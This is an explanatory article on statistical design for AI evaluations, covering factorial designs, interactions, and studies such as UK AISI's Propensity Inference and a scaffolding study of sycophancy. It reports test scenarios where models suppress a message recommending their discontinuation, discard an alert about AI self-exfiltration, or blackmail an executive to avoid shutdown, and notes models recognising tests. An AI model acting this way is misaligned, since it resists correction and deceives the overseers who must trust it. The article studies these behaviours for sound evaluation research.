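Testing the other four cells would separate the effect of privacy from the interaction between the first two factors, but the evaluators would then have run the full factorial. In those cells, the third column is minus the product of the first two, so the same calculation gives c₃ − c₁₂. If privacy has no effect, the result is −6 points. Averaging this with the +6 from the first four cells gives an effect of zero for privacy, and half the difference between them gives an interaction of 6.

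Larger designs can place the confusion where it is likely to do less harm. A typical quarter-fraction of six factors uses 16 of the 64 cells. NIST notes that its main effects are aliased with three-factor interactions, although some two-factor interactions are still aliased with each other. By contrast, *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives a four-run experiment in which temperature and catalyst always change together, so even their main effects can't be separated. Comparisons of AI systems can have this flaw by accident, as when Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were compared under different harnesses.

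### Random combinations and covering arrays

Evaluators can also choose each factor's level at random for every trial, independently of the other factors. Any correlation between two factors is then due to chance and shrinks as trials accumulate. Every trial contributes to the estimate of every main effect, and analysts can look for interactions later without having decided in advance which ones to leave unmeasured.

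The drawback is that each cell gets very few trials. If evaluators spread 4,096 trials at random over 4,096 equally likely cells, about 1,500 cells will have none and most of the others will have only one or two. Evaluators must then use a statistical model to estimate the rate in a particular cell, because the cell has too few trials to measure it directly.

Software testers often aim instead to find any combination that causes a failure. They use *covering arrays*, lists of tests in which every pair of levels, or every triple, occurs at least once. Kuhn and colleagues give an array of 13 tests that covers every triple of levels for ten two-level parameters, where a full factorial would need 1,024. For an application that has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database, ten tests cover every pair of components. Finding the smallest array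 is computationally hard, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, but software tools build good ones and can leave out impossible combinations.

Randomly chosen tests cover most of the combinations that a covering array does, but covering all of them takes many more tests. For ten parameters with four values each, a covering array includes every combination of values for any three parameters in 151 tests. In Kuhn and colleagues' comparison, 151 random tests covered 90% of these combinations, and it took 914 random tests to cover them all.

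The case for covering arrays rests on evidence that software failures usually depend on only a few parameter values. In a NASA database application that Kuhn and colleagues cite, a single parameter value triggered 67% of the failures. Combinations of at most two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of at most three for 98%. Across several kinds of software, no failure required a combination of more than six values. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that testing only pairs of values may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

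It is unclear how far this evidence applies to language models, whose behaviour does not come from explicit rules such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume above 300". Their responses to the same input also vary between runs. If a triple of levels leads to misbehaviour in 5% of trials, a single test of it will miss the problem 95% of the time, and evaluators would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A covering array, like any small design, may also reveal a problem without identifying its cause. The four cells in the aliasing example contain every pair of levels, so they expose the 19% rate, but they do not show whether privacy contributes to it.

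### The UK AI Security Institute's study

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, used random combinations of conditions on a large scale in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). The study examined what makes language models take *unsanctioned* actions, which violate norms or human intentions without anyone having asked for them. The researchers built 11 test environments from six basic scenarios. In one, a model that filters a chief executive's messages can suppress a recommendation to discontinue the AI. In another, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI copying itself out of the company's systems. A second language model, GPT-5, judged each trial against a written description of the specific behaviour.

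The researchers varied twelve factors and called six of them strategic, because those six change what an agent would gain or risk by acting against its users. The choice draws on the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation.

| Factor | Levels | What varies |
|---|---|---|
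| **Strategic** | | |
| Goal instruction | 2 | Whether the system prompt gives the AI a goal |
| Goal conflict | 2 | Whether the humans' goals conflict with the AI's |
| Threat | 3 | Replacement, a milder or indirect threat, or none |
| Oversight | 2 | Whether a human seems likely to review the AI's actions |
| Efficacy | 2 | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose |
| Reasoning privacy | 8 | What the prompt claims about who can read the reasoning |
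| **Non-strategic** | | |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | 5 | From encouraging creativity to forbidding misaligned acts |
| Independence instruction | 5 | From acting alone to consulting humans |
| Reasoning instruction | 6 | How the AI should think about the task |
| Filler | 2 | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
| Date | 8 | When the scenario takes place |
| Reasoning tag | 8 | The label the AI puts around its reasoning |

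They ran 628,653 trials on 23 models from four companies, the newest being Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They drew each factor's level independently for each trial, but some levels were more likely than others. Goal conflict was present in 75% of trials, and each of the three instructions against unwanted behaviour appeared in 5%. They used only six basic scenarios because it was hard to design situations in which all twelve factors made sense, and four of the six still lack at least one factor.

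The analysis uses *logistic regression*, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Let F₁ to F₁₂ be the levels of the twelve factors in a trial. The model assumes that

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

which is the same as

log-odds = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

The intercept b sets the general level of misbehaviour, and each c assigns a number to every level of one factor. With b = −3, for example, the probability is 4.7% when all the c terms are zero. A level that adds 0.69 doubles the odds and raises the probability to 9.1%, and a second such level raises it to 16.6%. When the researchers pool models and environments, they fit a separate b for each model-environment pair but use the same c values for all pairs. The fit is Bayesian, so it starts from a stated range of plausible values and updates it with the data.

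This formula predicts the rate in all 7,372,800 cells from an intercept and 41 differences between levels. So few numbers are enough because the formula is based on the assumption that the factors' effects add up on the log-odds scale, with no interactions between them.

### Why the study measured relative rates

Järviniemi and colleagues report effects as odds ratios. They regard a rise from 1% to 5% as much more significant than one from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points. Rises from 1% to 2%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds. UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, describes an odds ratio of 1.5 as roughly 1.5 times the rate. That approximation works only for rare behaviour. At a starting rate of 50%, an odds ratio of 1.5 gives a rate of 60%, not 75%.

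They argue for studying changes mainly because a single rate is compatible with too many explanations. A model that resists shutdown in a test may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found a prompt that could push it into almost anything. Removing the threat to the model while keeping the rest of the scenario helps to separate these explanations. Similarly, a newly trained model that rarely interferes with shutdown may care less about its survival, or it may just be more reluctant to interfere with any process that humans have set up. These two explanations lead to different predictions for a threat that does not look like a shutdown. Comparing how often the model interferes when interference would work with how often it does so when interference would be futile gives more direct evidence about self-preservation.

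This is a good reason to measure relative rates when the aim is to explain behaviour. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs the absolute rate, because an odds ratio of 2 can mean a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 20% to 33%. The starting rate depends on b, and its value in a new environment can't be determined from trials in the tested ones. In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of trials in one environment and in none of 1,448 trials in another. GPT-5 took unsanctioned actions in 30% of trials in one environment and in none of the trials in the other ten.

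### Environments tuned until the model misbehaves

When the researchers first built their environments, they usually saw no unsanctioned behaviour. They rewrote the environments until it appeared, sometimes trying about a dozen modifications. This creates a risk of *circular analysis*, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to select what they study and to draw conclusions about it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) warned brain researchers about this practice. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall change in a group of neurons and then divide them by their initial activity. The neurons that started low now seem to have become more active, which can happen by chance alone because an unusually low reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

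The same thing can happen in an AI evaluation. An evaluator might write 20 wordings of a scenario in which a company threatens to replace a model, run each wording 20 times, and keep the one with the most misbehaviour. If every wording leads to misbehaviour in 5% of trials, the one the evaluator keeps will, on average, have shown about three cases in 20 trials, or 16%. If the evaluator then removes the threat and runs that wording again, the rate will fall to about 5% even if the threat had no effect, just as it would after an irrelevant change such as removing a comma.

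New trials of the chosen wording would correct this error, but not a subtler one. Some wordings may really produce more misbehaviour, but only in the exact scenario on which the evaluator tuned them. The rate then stays high however often the trials are repeated, and falls when something in the scenario changes. The evaluator may attribute to the threat an effect that depended on the wording happening to suit that threat.

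Järviniemi and colleagues took two precautions. They tested each modification on randomly drawn combinations of factors, aiming to raise the average rate across all combinations rather than the rate in the most suspicious one. They also tested it on randomly chosen models, to avoid tuning an environment to a single model. Their results are also somewhat reassuring, because small changes such as rephrasing the user's instructions had almost no effect. If the environments depended on precise wording, such changes should have lowered the rate.

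The precautions only partly solve the problem. Since 75% of the trials had a goal conflict, modifications that worked with a conflict influenced the tuning more than those that worked without one. The researchers acknowledge that this could make misbehaviour look rarer than it is in the less common conditions, which would exaggerate the effect of goal conflict. They think the bias is small but do not measure it. Random selection also does not make the environments typical of ordinary use, because the researchers still chose them for being able to elicit misbehaviour.

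A placebo can provide another check. Thomson built Prism, a set of AI agents for running experiments on evaluations, and describes using it on a scenario in which GPT-4.1 can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The agents planned three versions of the prompt: the original, one without the sentences that encourage the model to act on its own, and one with neutral sentences of similar length in their place. If misbehaviour falls equally in the last two, the drop does not depend on what the neutral sentences say, and disturbing the prompt may be enough to cause it.

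An earlier round, without the placebo, also showed that scoring can create an apparent effect. The scored blackmail rate fell from 85% to 62.5% when the sentences were removed, but a second check of 25 transcripts from each version found blackmail in every one. Without the sentences, the model made fewer direct threats and more veiled ones, which the first scorer was worse at recognising.

### What influenced the models

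Four factors had the largest effects: goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about acting independently. UK AISI estimates an odds ratio of roughly 1.5 for each of the first two. Where either of these had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour, as the researchers had expected, in 92% of cases. Threats and claims about private reasoning had less consistent effects. Whether the action would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not weighing consequences closely. But the researchers had often conveyed this factor in a brief hint, while goal conflicts took up several paragraphs.

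To compare strategic with non-strategic factors, they fitted the regression four times: with the strategic factors only (A), the non-strategic ones only (B), all twelve (C) and none (D). Each letter stands for the fit's log-likelihood, a measure of how well it accounts for the observed outcomes. The strategic factors' share of the explanation is the average of what they add to an empty model and what they add to the other six factors, divided by what all twelve add:

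share = ½ · [(A − D) + (C − B)] / (C − D)

For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%, with an average slightly above half. The researchers found no clear trend as models became more capable. UK AISI notes that a different choice of factors might have produced a different split. The non-strategic group also had more ways to fit the data, with 28 free differences between levels against 13 for the strategic group. The researchers did not correct for this, but they expect that a correction would raise the strategic share only slightly. The share does not divide variance as sensitivity analysis does.

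The clearest trend was that more capable models responded more strongly to goal conflict, but much of this trend came from one environment, in which a user tells the AI to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as unsanctioned because the matter was urgent. The researchers accept that this may be a sensible response. When they excluded four environments where the behaviour could have a similarly innocent explanation, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

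UK AISI nevertheless concludes that the results support treating some earlier examples of misbehaviour as partly a sign of genuine misalignment. The paper states that its observations provide no direct evidence on that question, and the result without the four environments supports this more cautious reading. Some models' transcripts also included remarks that the scenario was, or might be, a test. Such remarks appeared in 30% of the Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts checked, and goal conflict made them more likely among the Claude 4.5 models. Changing a factor may therefore alter behaviour partly by making the scenario look more artificial.

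### The interactions left out

The main regression assumes that factors do not interact, so two factors that each double the odds must together multiply them by four. The appendices report one exploratory test of this assumption. The researchers checked whether efficacy mattered more when the AI had a goal, when there was no oversight, or with particular reasoning instructions, and found no significant interactions. The test covered only three of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve factors, and all three involved efficacy, which had little effect itself. It is therefore weak evidence that the other pairs do not interact.

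They gave three reasons for stopping there: estimates of interactions are less precise, interactions are probably smaller than main effects, and many would average out when data from different models and environments are pooled. The last reason doesn't apply to a company that uses one model in one setting, because the interactions would not average out there.

In other results from the paper, the effects of some factors did depend on the model or the environment. More filler increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference to Google's. A pooled coefficient for filler would describe none of these groups well. Goal conflict had its largest effect in the chip-purchase environment.

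The researchers also checked how closely the regression fits. For a few pairs of model and environment, they ran randomly selected combinations 30 times each to estimate each combination's rate. They then compared the regression's predictions with the best predictions possible given those rates. Even a version with added features specific to each environment achieved on average about half of the possible improvement, and the twelve-factor version often achieved much less. Missing interactions could explain part of the gap. So could features that neither version recorded, such as the random choice of documents in one environment, which the researchers blame for the poor fit to one model.

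The researchers drew the levels independently and published their transcripts, so others can search more thoroughly for interactions by adding terms to the regression and fitting it again. Including all 66 pairs would require 734 more coefficients, and some combinations are rare. For example, a trial with no goal, no conflict and the most detailed instruction against misalignment comes up about once in 730 draws.

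## How are interactions between a system and its environment detected?

To check for an interaction, evaluators need results from at least two systems in the same two or more environments. Suppose they run the missing trials in the earlier four-cell example and find that regime B misbehaves in context Y 30% of the time, well above all the predictions.

| | Context X | Context Y | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
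| Regime A | 2% | 4% | +2 points |
| Regime B | 10% | 30% | +20 points |

The *interaction contrast* is the difference between the two changes:

(p_BY − p_BX) − (p_AY − p_AX) = (30 − 10) − (4 − 2) = 18 percentage points

Comparing the regimes within each context gives the same number, (30 − 4) − (10 − 2) = 18. We can therefore say either that the context affects the regimes differently or that the gap between regimes depends on the context.

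The same calculation works in odds, with ratios in place of differences. Context Y multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 2.04 under regime A and by 3.86 under regime B, and 3.86/2.04 is about 1.9. A ratio of 1 would mean no interaction. As we saw earlier, whether regime and context interact depends on the scale:

| Rate for regime B in context Y | Contrast in percentage points | Ratio of odds ratios |
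|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 18.5% | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 18 | 1.9 |

The scale also affects how strong the evidence is. With 200 trials per cell, the four rates mean 4, 8, 20 and 60 cases of misbehaviour. The 95% interval around the 18 points runs from about 10 to 26, so there is clearly an interaction in percentage points. The interval around the ratio of 1.9 runs from about 0.5 to 7.2, which includes 1, the value for no interaction in odds. This interval is wide because the 4 and 8 cases under regime A are too few to estimate its odds ratio precisely. The evaluators would need about 1,800 trials per cell for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size in odds.

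Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, suggest choosing the scale according to the purpose of the study. In one of their examples, a Swedish study of lung cancer, the comparison group neither smoked nor worked with asbestos. People who only smoked had 21.7 times that group's risk, people only exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times, and people with both exposures had 43.1 times. The combined figure would be about 221 if the effects multiplied and 30.9 if they added. The data were consistent with addition but not with multiplication. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. Smoking seemed to add about as many cancers per thousand people among asbestos workers as among others, so they had no reason to single out the asbestos workers. A company that wants to know how many extra incidents a new context will cause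 should likewise compare incident rates in percentage points.

### Changes of size and changes of direction

Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction *removable* if some change of scale makes it disappear. The interaction in the four-cell example is removable, because context Y raises the rate under both regimes and regime B is worse in both contexts. One could invent a scale on which the steps from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 30% are equal, but Berrington de González and Cox advise against using a scale that nobody can interpret just to remove an interaction.

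Changing the scale cannot remove a reversal. If regime B's rate had fallen from 10% to 6% in context Y, the context would have made one regime worse and the other better in percentage points, odds or any other scale that keeps the rates in order. Rankings can also reverse when the context moves both rates in the same direction. Suppose context Y raises regime A's rate from 2% to 20% and regime B's from 10% to 12%. A developer who chose regime A for its results in context X would have chosen the worse regime for context Y. A later section describes a reversal between training environments in the effect of model size.

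Reversals are relatively rare in medicine, according to Berrington de González and Cox, but usually matter when they occur. In a large British study, women of normal weight who had used one kind of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had never used it, while obese women who had used it had 0.67 times the risk. An average over all the women would have described neither group. But an analyst who counts only reversals as interactions will miss changes in the size of an effect that matter in practice, such as the rise to 30% in the four-cell example.

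### Why interactions need more trials

Berrington de González and Cox see the absence of interactions with important features as "a partial base for hope" that a conclusion will hold in new situations. However, a study can be too small to detect an interaction that exists.

Suppose each of the four cells has n trials, and the outcome of a single trial has standard deviation σ. The observed rate in each cell then has variance σ²/n. To estimate the main effect of context, we average the two cells with context Y and subtract the average of the two with context X. Each cell gets a weight of one half, so the variance is

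4 · (1/4) · σ²/n = σ²/n

In the interaction contrast, each cell has a weight of one, so the variance is 4σ²/n. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is σ/√n for the main effect and 2σ/√n for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect therefore takes four times as many trials. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it equally reliably takes another factor of four, or 16 times as many trials in all. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a statistics blog post, begins its explanation of the rule with the doubled standard error.

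The same blog's original post (2018) describes 1,000 hypothetical studies, each with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect, and an interaction half as large as that effect. Only about 108 of the studies would report a significant interaction, and about four of those would get its direction wrong. The rest would overestimate it, because an estimate must be at least 2.8 times the true value to be significant in a study this size. Looking for significant interactions in small studies therefore misses most of the real ones and overestimates those it finds.

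The 16-fold increase in trials does not depend on how the software codes the factors. *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) points out that main effects and interactions have equal standard errors under one common coding, which writes the two levels of each factor as −1 and +1. Under this coding, a main effect's coefficient is half the size of the effect, and an interaction's coefficient is a quarter of the size of the interaction. An interaction half the size of the main effect therefore has a coefficient a quarter as large, and detecting it still takes 16 times as many trials.

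It does depend on how large the interaction is. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* classifies interactions by whether the second factor reverses an effect, removes it or only weakens it. Suppose evaluators know how many trials per cell they need to detect the effect of a context on one system. To detect that a second system responds differently, they need these multiples of that number:

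| Effect on the second system | Trials needed per cell |
|---|---|
| Equally large but in the opposite direction | 0.5 times |
| None | 2 times |
| 70% smaller | 4 times |
| 50% smaller | 8 times |

A full reversal is therefore the interaction that takes the fewest participants to detect. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives an example in which a second factor reduces an effect by 70%. If a study of the original effect needs 100 people in two groups, a study of the interaction needs 800 in four groups. In *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, a trial needs 664 participants to detect an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

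Data Colada also warns against inferring an interaction because one effect is significant and another is not. Suppose a new context raises misbehaviour by 5 points in one model and by 3 points in another, each with a standard error of 2 points. Only the first rise is significant, but the difference between the two rises is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, so the data provide almost no evidence that the models respond differently. Evaluators should calculate this difference and its confidence interval, which also shows how large an interaction the data can rule out.

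### Six models in four setups

AI evaluators can often run more trials than medical researchers can. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety scores from direct use of a model still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. Gringras gave six models every question from four benchmarks in each of four setups. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

In the direct setup, the model received the question in a single call. The three scaffolds were:

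- *ReAct*, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, here a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search within the prompt.
- *Multi-agent*, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- *Map-reduce*, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them without seeing the original, and a final call combines the answers.

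The benchmarks measured social bias (BBQ), resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusal of harmful requests but not harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench), and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinions. Each answer counted as safe or unsafe, but the definition of "safe" differed between benchmarks.

Across all benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe in direct use, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Before collecting data, Gringras decided to treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct use if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 2 percentage points of zero. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold met this standard, but their scores were still significantly lower than in direct use, because in a study this large even a difference of less than one point can be statistically significant. Map-reduce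 lowered the score by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

These averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives the share of safe answers on all benchmarks and on sycophancy alone, where "safe" means that the model did not side with the user:

| Model | All benchmarks, direct | Change with map-reduce | Sycophancy, direct | Sycophancy, map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
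| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | – | – | – |

Gemini has no sycophancy results because a different version of the model had answered those questions, so Gringras excluded them.

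On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average rate of safe answers by only 0.4 points, but Opus's rate fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8. The difference between these two changes, the interaction contrast, is 35.6 points, about nine times its standard error if we treat the answers as independent. Map-reduce halved Opus's odds of a safe answer and multiplied Llama's by 3.4. Because the effects go in opposite directions, no change of scale would remove the interaction. Opus also dropped from first to third among the five models. An evaluator who knew only the average would have concluded that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy and missed the large changes in both models.

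Gringras also tested whether the scaffolds had the same effect on every model. Six models and four setups give (6 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 15 independent interaction contrasts, and the test rejected the hypothesis that all of them are zero on the log-odds scale (p < 10⁻⁹⁴). The test still rejected this hypothesis when Opus was excluded.

The scaffolds also interacted with the benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points but raised the refusal scores by 8.4 points. The multi-agent scaffold was equivalent to direct use on average but had a large effect on some questions. Half of the BBQ questions come with a passage that does not contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy on these questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% where the passage did contain the answer. In a follow-up experiment, strong instructions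 to check for bias made models answer "unknown" more often even when the passage contained the answer. The critic in the multi-agent scaffold may have had the same effect.

### The missing answer options

Most of the questions in the study were multiple-choice, but map-reduce was removing the answer options. Gringras recorded the calls in 150 map-reduce runs and found options in half of the inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 calls that answered sub-questions. The final call received the options again and had to match them to answers that other calls had written without them.

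To measure how much this mattered, Gringras added the options to every sub-question and ran 200 of the TruthfulQA and BBQ questions again on five models. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
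| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options brought back 103 of them, about 60%. Opus regained almost all of its lost safe answers, and Llama regained none. The modified prompts also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may account for part of the recovery.

A separate experiment suggests that answer options can matter even without a scaffold. Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7% of the time with options and 53.3% without. GPT-5.2 did best with options and Opus without them. But a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gap may partly reflect the difference in scoring.

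The loss of options does not explain why Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions on sycophancy, since the restoration test did not include those questions. Gringras tentatively attributes the difference to the models sometimes copying the user's political leanings, values or opinions into the sub-questions when they split up a sycophancy question. Opus did so for 50% of the questions and Llama for 26%. Opus gave a non-sycophantic answer 19% of the time when it had copied such details and 46% of the time when it hadn't. This comparison isn't controlled, because a model may copy opinions on the same questions where it is most inclined to agree.

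### How far the scaffold results extend

The 7.3-point drop was measured with one implementation of map-reduce. In a small test on 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's version lowered accuracy by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a common framework for AI agents, lowered it by 4 points. The LangChain version also includes the original question in the calls that answer sub-questions. "Map-reduce" is therefore too broad to serve as a single factor level, and a company using another version cannot assume the same drop. Many commercial scaffolds can search for outside information, but none of those in the main study could.

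The study also has a single author, who built the software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When Opus is excluded from the results, the average drop with map-reduce is 5.6 points. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and scoring rules in advance, published the code, and reports departures from the plan, including replacing the original sycophancy questions, which turned out not to measure sycophancy. An earlier version of the paper identified refusals by keywords instead of with a language-model judge. Relative to the judge's results, the keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The opposite changes in Opus and Llama don't depend on a judge, since a program compared their multiple-choice answers with a fixed key. An independent team using its own software still needs to confirm the exact size of these changes.

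### Describing many systems in many environments

With many systems and environments, a list of separate contrasts becomes hard to read. Plant breeders have the same difficulty when they grow many varieties of a crop at many sites. A common solution is *Finlay-Wilkinson regression*, named after two researchers who applied it to barley trials in Australia in 1963. They measured how good each site was by the average yield of all the varieties grown there, and then fitted a straight line for each variety:

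yield of variety i at site j = aᵢ + bᵢ · eⱼ

Here eⱼ is the average yield at site j minus the average over all sites, aᵢ is the variety's average yield, and the slope bᵢ measures how sensitive the variety is to the quality of the site. A variety with a slope of 1 gains and loses as much as the average variety, so there is no interaction if every slope is 1. A variety with a slope of 2 gains twice as much at good sites and loses twice as much at poor ones, and one with a slope near 0 yields about the same everywhere.

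We can apply the method to the five models in Gringras's study that have results on all four benchmarks. Their average score was 73.7% in direct use, 73.3% with ReAct, 72.8% with the multi-agent scaffold and 65.2% with map-reduce. The slopes are about 1.9 for DeepSeek, 1.8 for Opus, 0.7 for GPT-5.2, 0.5 for Mistral and 0.1 for Llama. Opus has the highest average score but is also among the most sensitive to the setup.

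Evaluators could test a few reference models in a new scaffold to see how difficult it is, and then use another model's slope to estimate its score there. These slopes would give weak estimates, because three of the four setups are almost equally good and the slopes depend almost entirely on map-reduce.

The method also assumes that an environment that is bad for one system tends to be bad for the others. On sycophancy, the five models averaged 33.9% in direct use and 34.3% with map-reduce. The regression would treat these environments as nearly identical, and no plausible slope could explain Opus's fall or Llama's rise between them. Berrington de González and Cox describe a related technique with the same weakness. It tests for an interaction proportional to the product of the row and column effects, and condenses the whole interaction into a single number. It detects that pattern well but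 can miss others.

### Tasks and instructions as environments

Besides the scaffold, a deployment context includes the task the model is carrying out. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied this task when models had to choose between two options. A model might be writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or answering the question on its own. In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which country has "better vibes" or is more democratic. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the preferences in every pair of contexts. The preferences differed significantly in 37% of these 300 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 5%.

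Part of this variation was a main effect of context. Compared with their average, all five models leaned more towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script and more towards the Global North when answering the bare question. An auditor who used only the bare question would therefore overstate every model's northern bias. The size of the context effect also depended on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33 of 60 comparisons were significant, compared with 15 of 60 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. In a second experiment, on how models value different outcomes, the models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts. But the implied exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, typically shifted by a factor of about 2.5.

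The effect of an instruction can also depend on the model. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to help users check their answers. Blinded raters scored this help from 0 to 2. The prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. The study had only 180 transcripts across 12 combinations of model and prompt, enough to detect a difference this large but not a subtle one.

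In a larger study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions in strategic games, Za, Panos and Cuhel found that the same instruction to be "rational" moved different models in opposite directions. A developer who had tested the instruction on one model could therefore make another behave worse by reusing it. The researchers could still forecast each model's decisions in new scenarios after calibrating on five to ten others, and the forecasts accounted for about half of the variation on average.

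## How many conditions must be sampled?

Gringras collected more than 60,000 answers, but from only four setups. The study is large for reporting how the models did in those four setups, but small for saying how they do across scaffolds in general. A factor is *fixed* if its levels are the only ones of interest, and *random* if they stand for a wider population of levels. An evaluator reporting only on the four setups can treat setup as fixed. To generalize to other scaffolds, the evaluator has to treat setup as random, and the sample then consists of four setups, however many answers came from each.

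The choice changes the margin of error. Suppose evaluators run a model 1,000 times in each of four scaffolds, and it fails in 10% of the trials. Suppose also that its true failure rate varies between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. With k scaffolds and n trials in each, the variance of the average is

σ²(scaffold)/k + σ²(trial)/(k · n)

The 95% margin is about ±0.9 points for a claim about those four scaffolds, where only the second term counts, and about ±6 points for a claim about the population they came from, where both terms count. Running a million trials per scaffold would reduce the larger margin only to ±5.9 points, whereas running 1,000 trials on each of sixteen scaffolds would halve it to ±3.

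The same factor can be fixed in one study and random in another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test questions and prompt wordings as random but models as fixed, because evaluators usually pick a model on purpose. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats models as random when dividing up the variance in its results. A developer choosing between two training regimes would treat the data and reward as fixed but the random seed as random, because no particular seed is of interest.

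### From Clark's fallacy to Yarkoni's crisis

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised a common mistake in research on language, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A researcher who wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs might test some volunteers on a short list of each. Researchers usually analysed such results by treating the volunteers as a sample of people but the words as the whole language. If some words are quicker to read than others, the average reading times for the two lists will differ even when those for nouns and verbs in general do not.

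Evaluators of AI systems can make the same mistake with prompts. Suppose they write five polite requests and five blunt ones to test whether politeness affects how often a model refuses. Suppose also that politeness has no effect, but refusal rates vary around 50% from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 runs of each prompt, a test that treats the prompts as fixed will give a significant result about 39% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 1,000 runs of each, the figure rises to about 76%, because the extra runs measure the chance difference between the two lists more precisely.

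Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated the statistical tests that psychologists were using. In extreme cases, a test that allowed for variation among people only, or among words only, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Clark's remedy was to combine the two test statistics, F₁ for people and F₂ for words, into a more cautious one:

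min F′ = F₁ · F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

Forster and Dickinson found that min F′ approximates the proper test well but is too conservative when the words vary little. Using min F′ can change a conclusion. In an example from seminar slides by Schuurman (2011), an effect of repetition was significant by F₁ and marginally significant by F₂, but its p-value by min F′ was 0.195.

Schuurman's slides also cover a reply to Clark by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who pointed out that researchers often do not choose words at random. If they match the two lists carefully, or rotate the same words through both conditions, differences between words mostly cancel out. The evaluators in the example could likewise write a polite and a blunt version of every request. They would still have to allow for an interaction, since politeness may matter for some requests and not for others.

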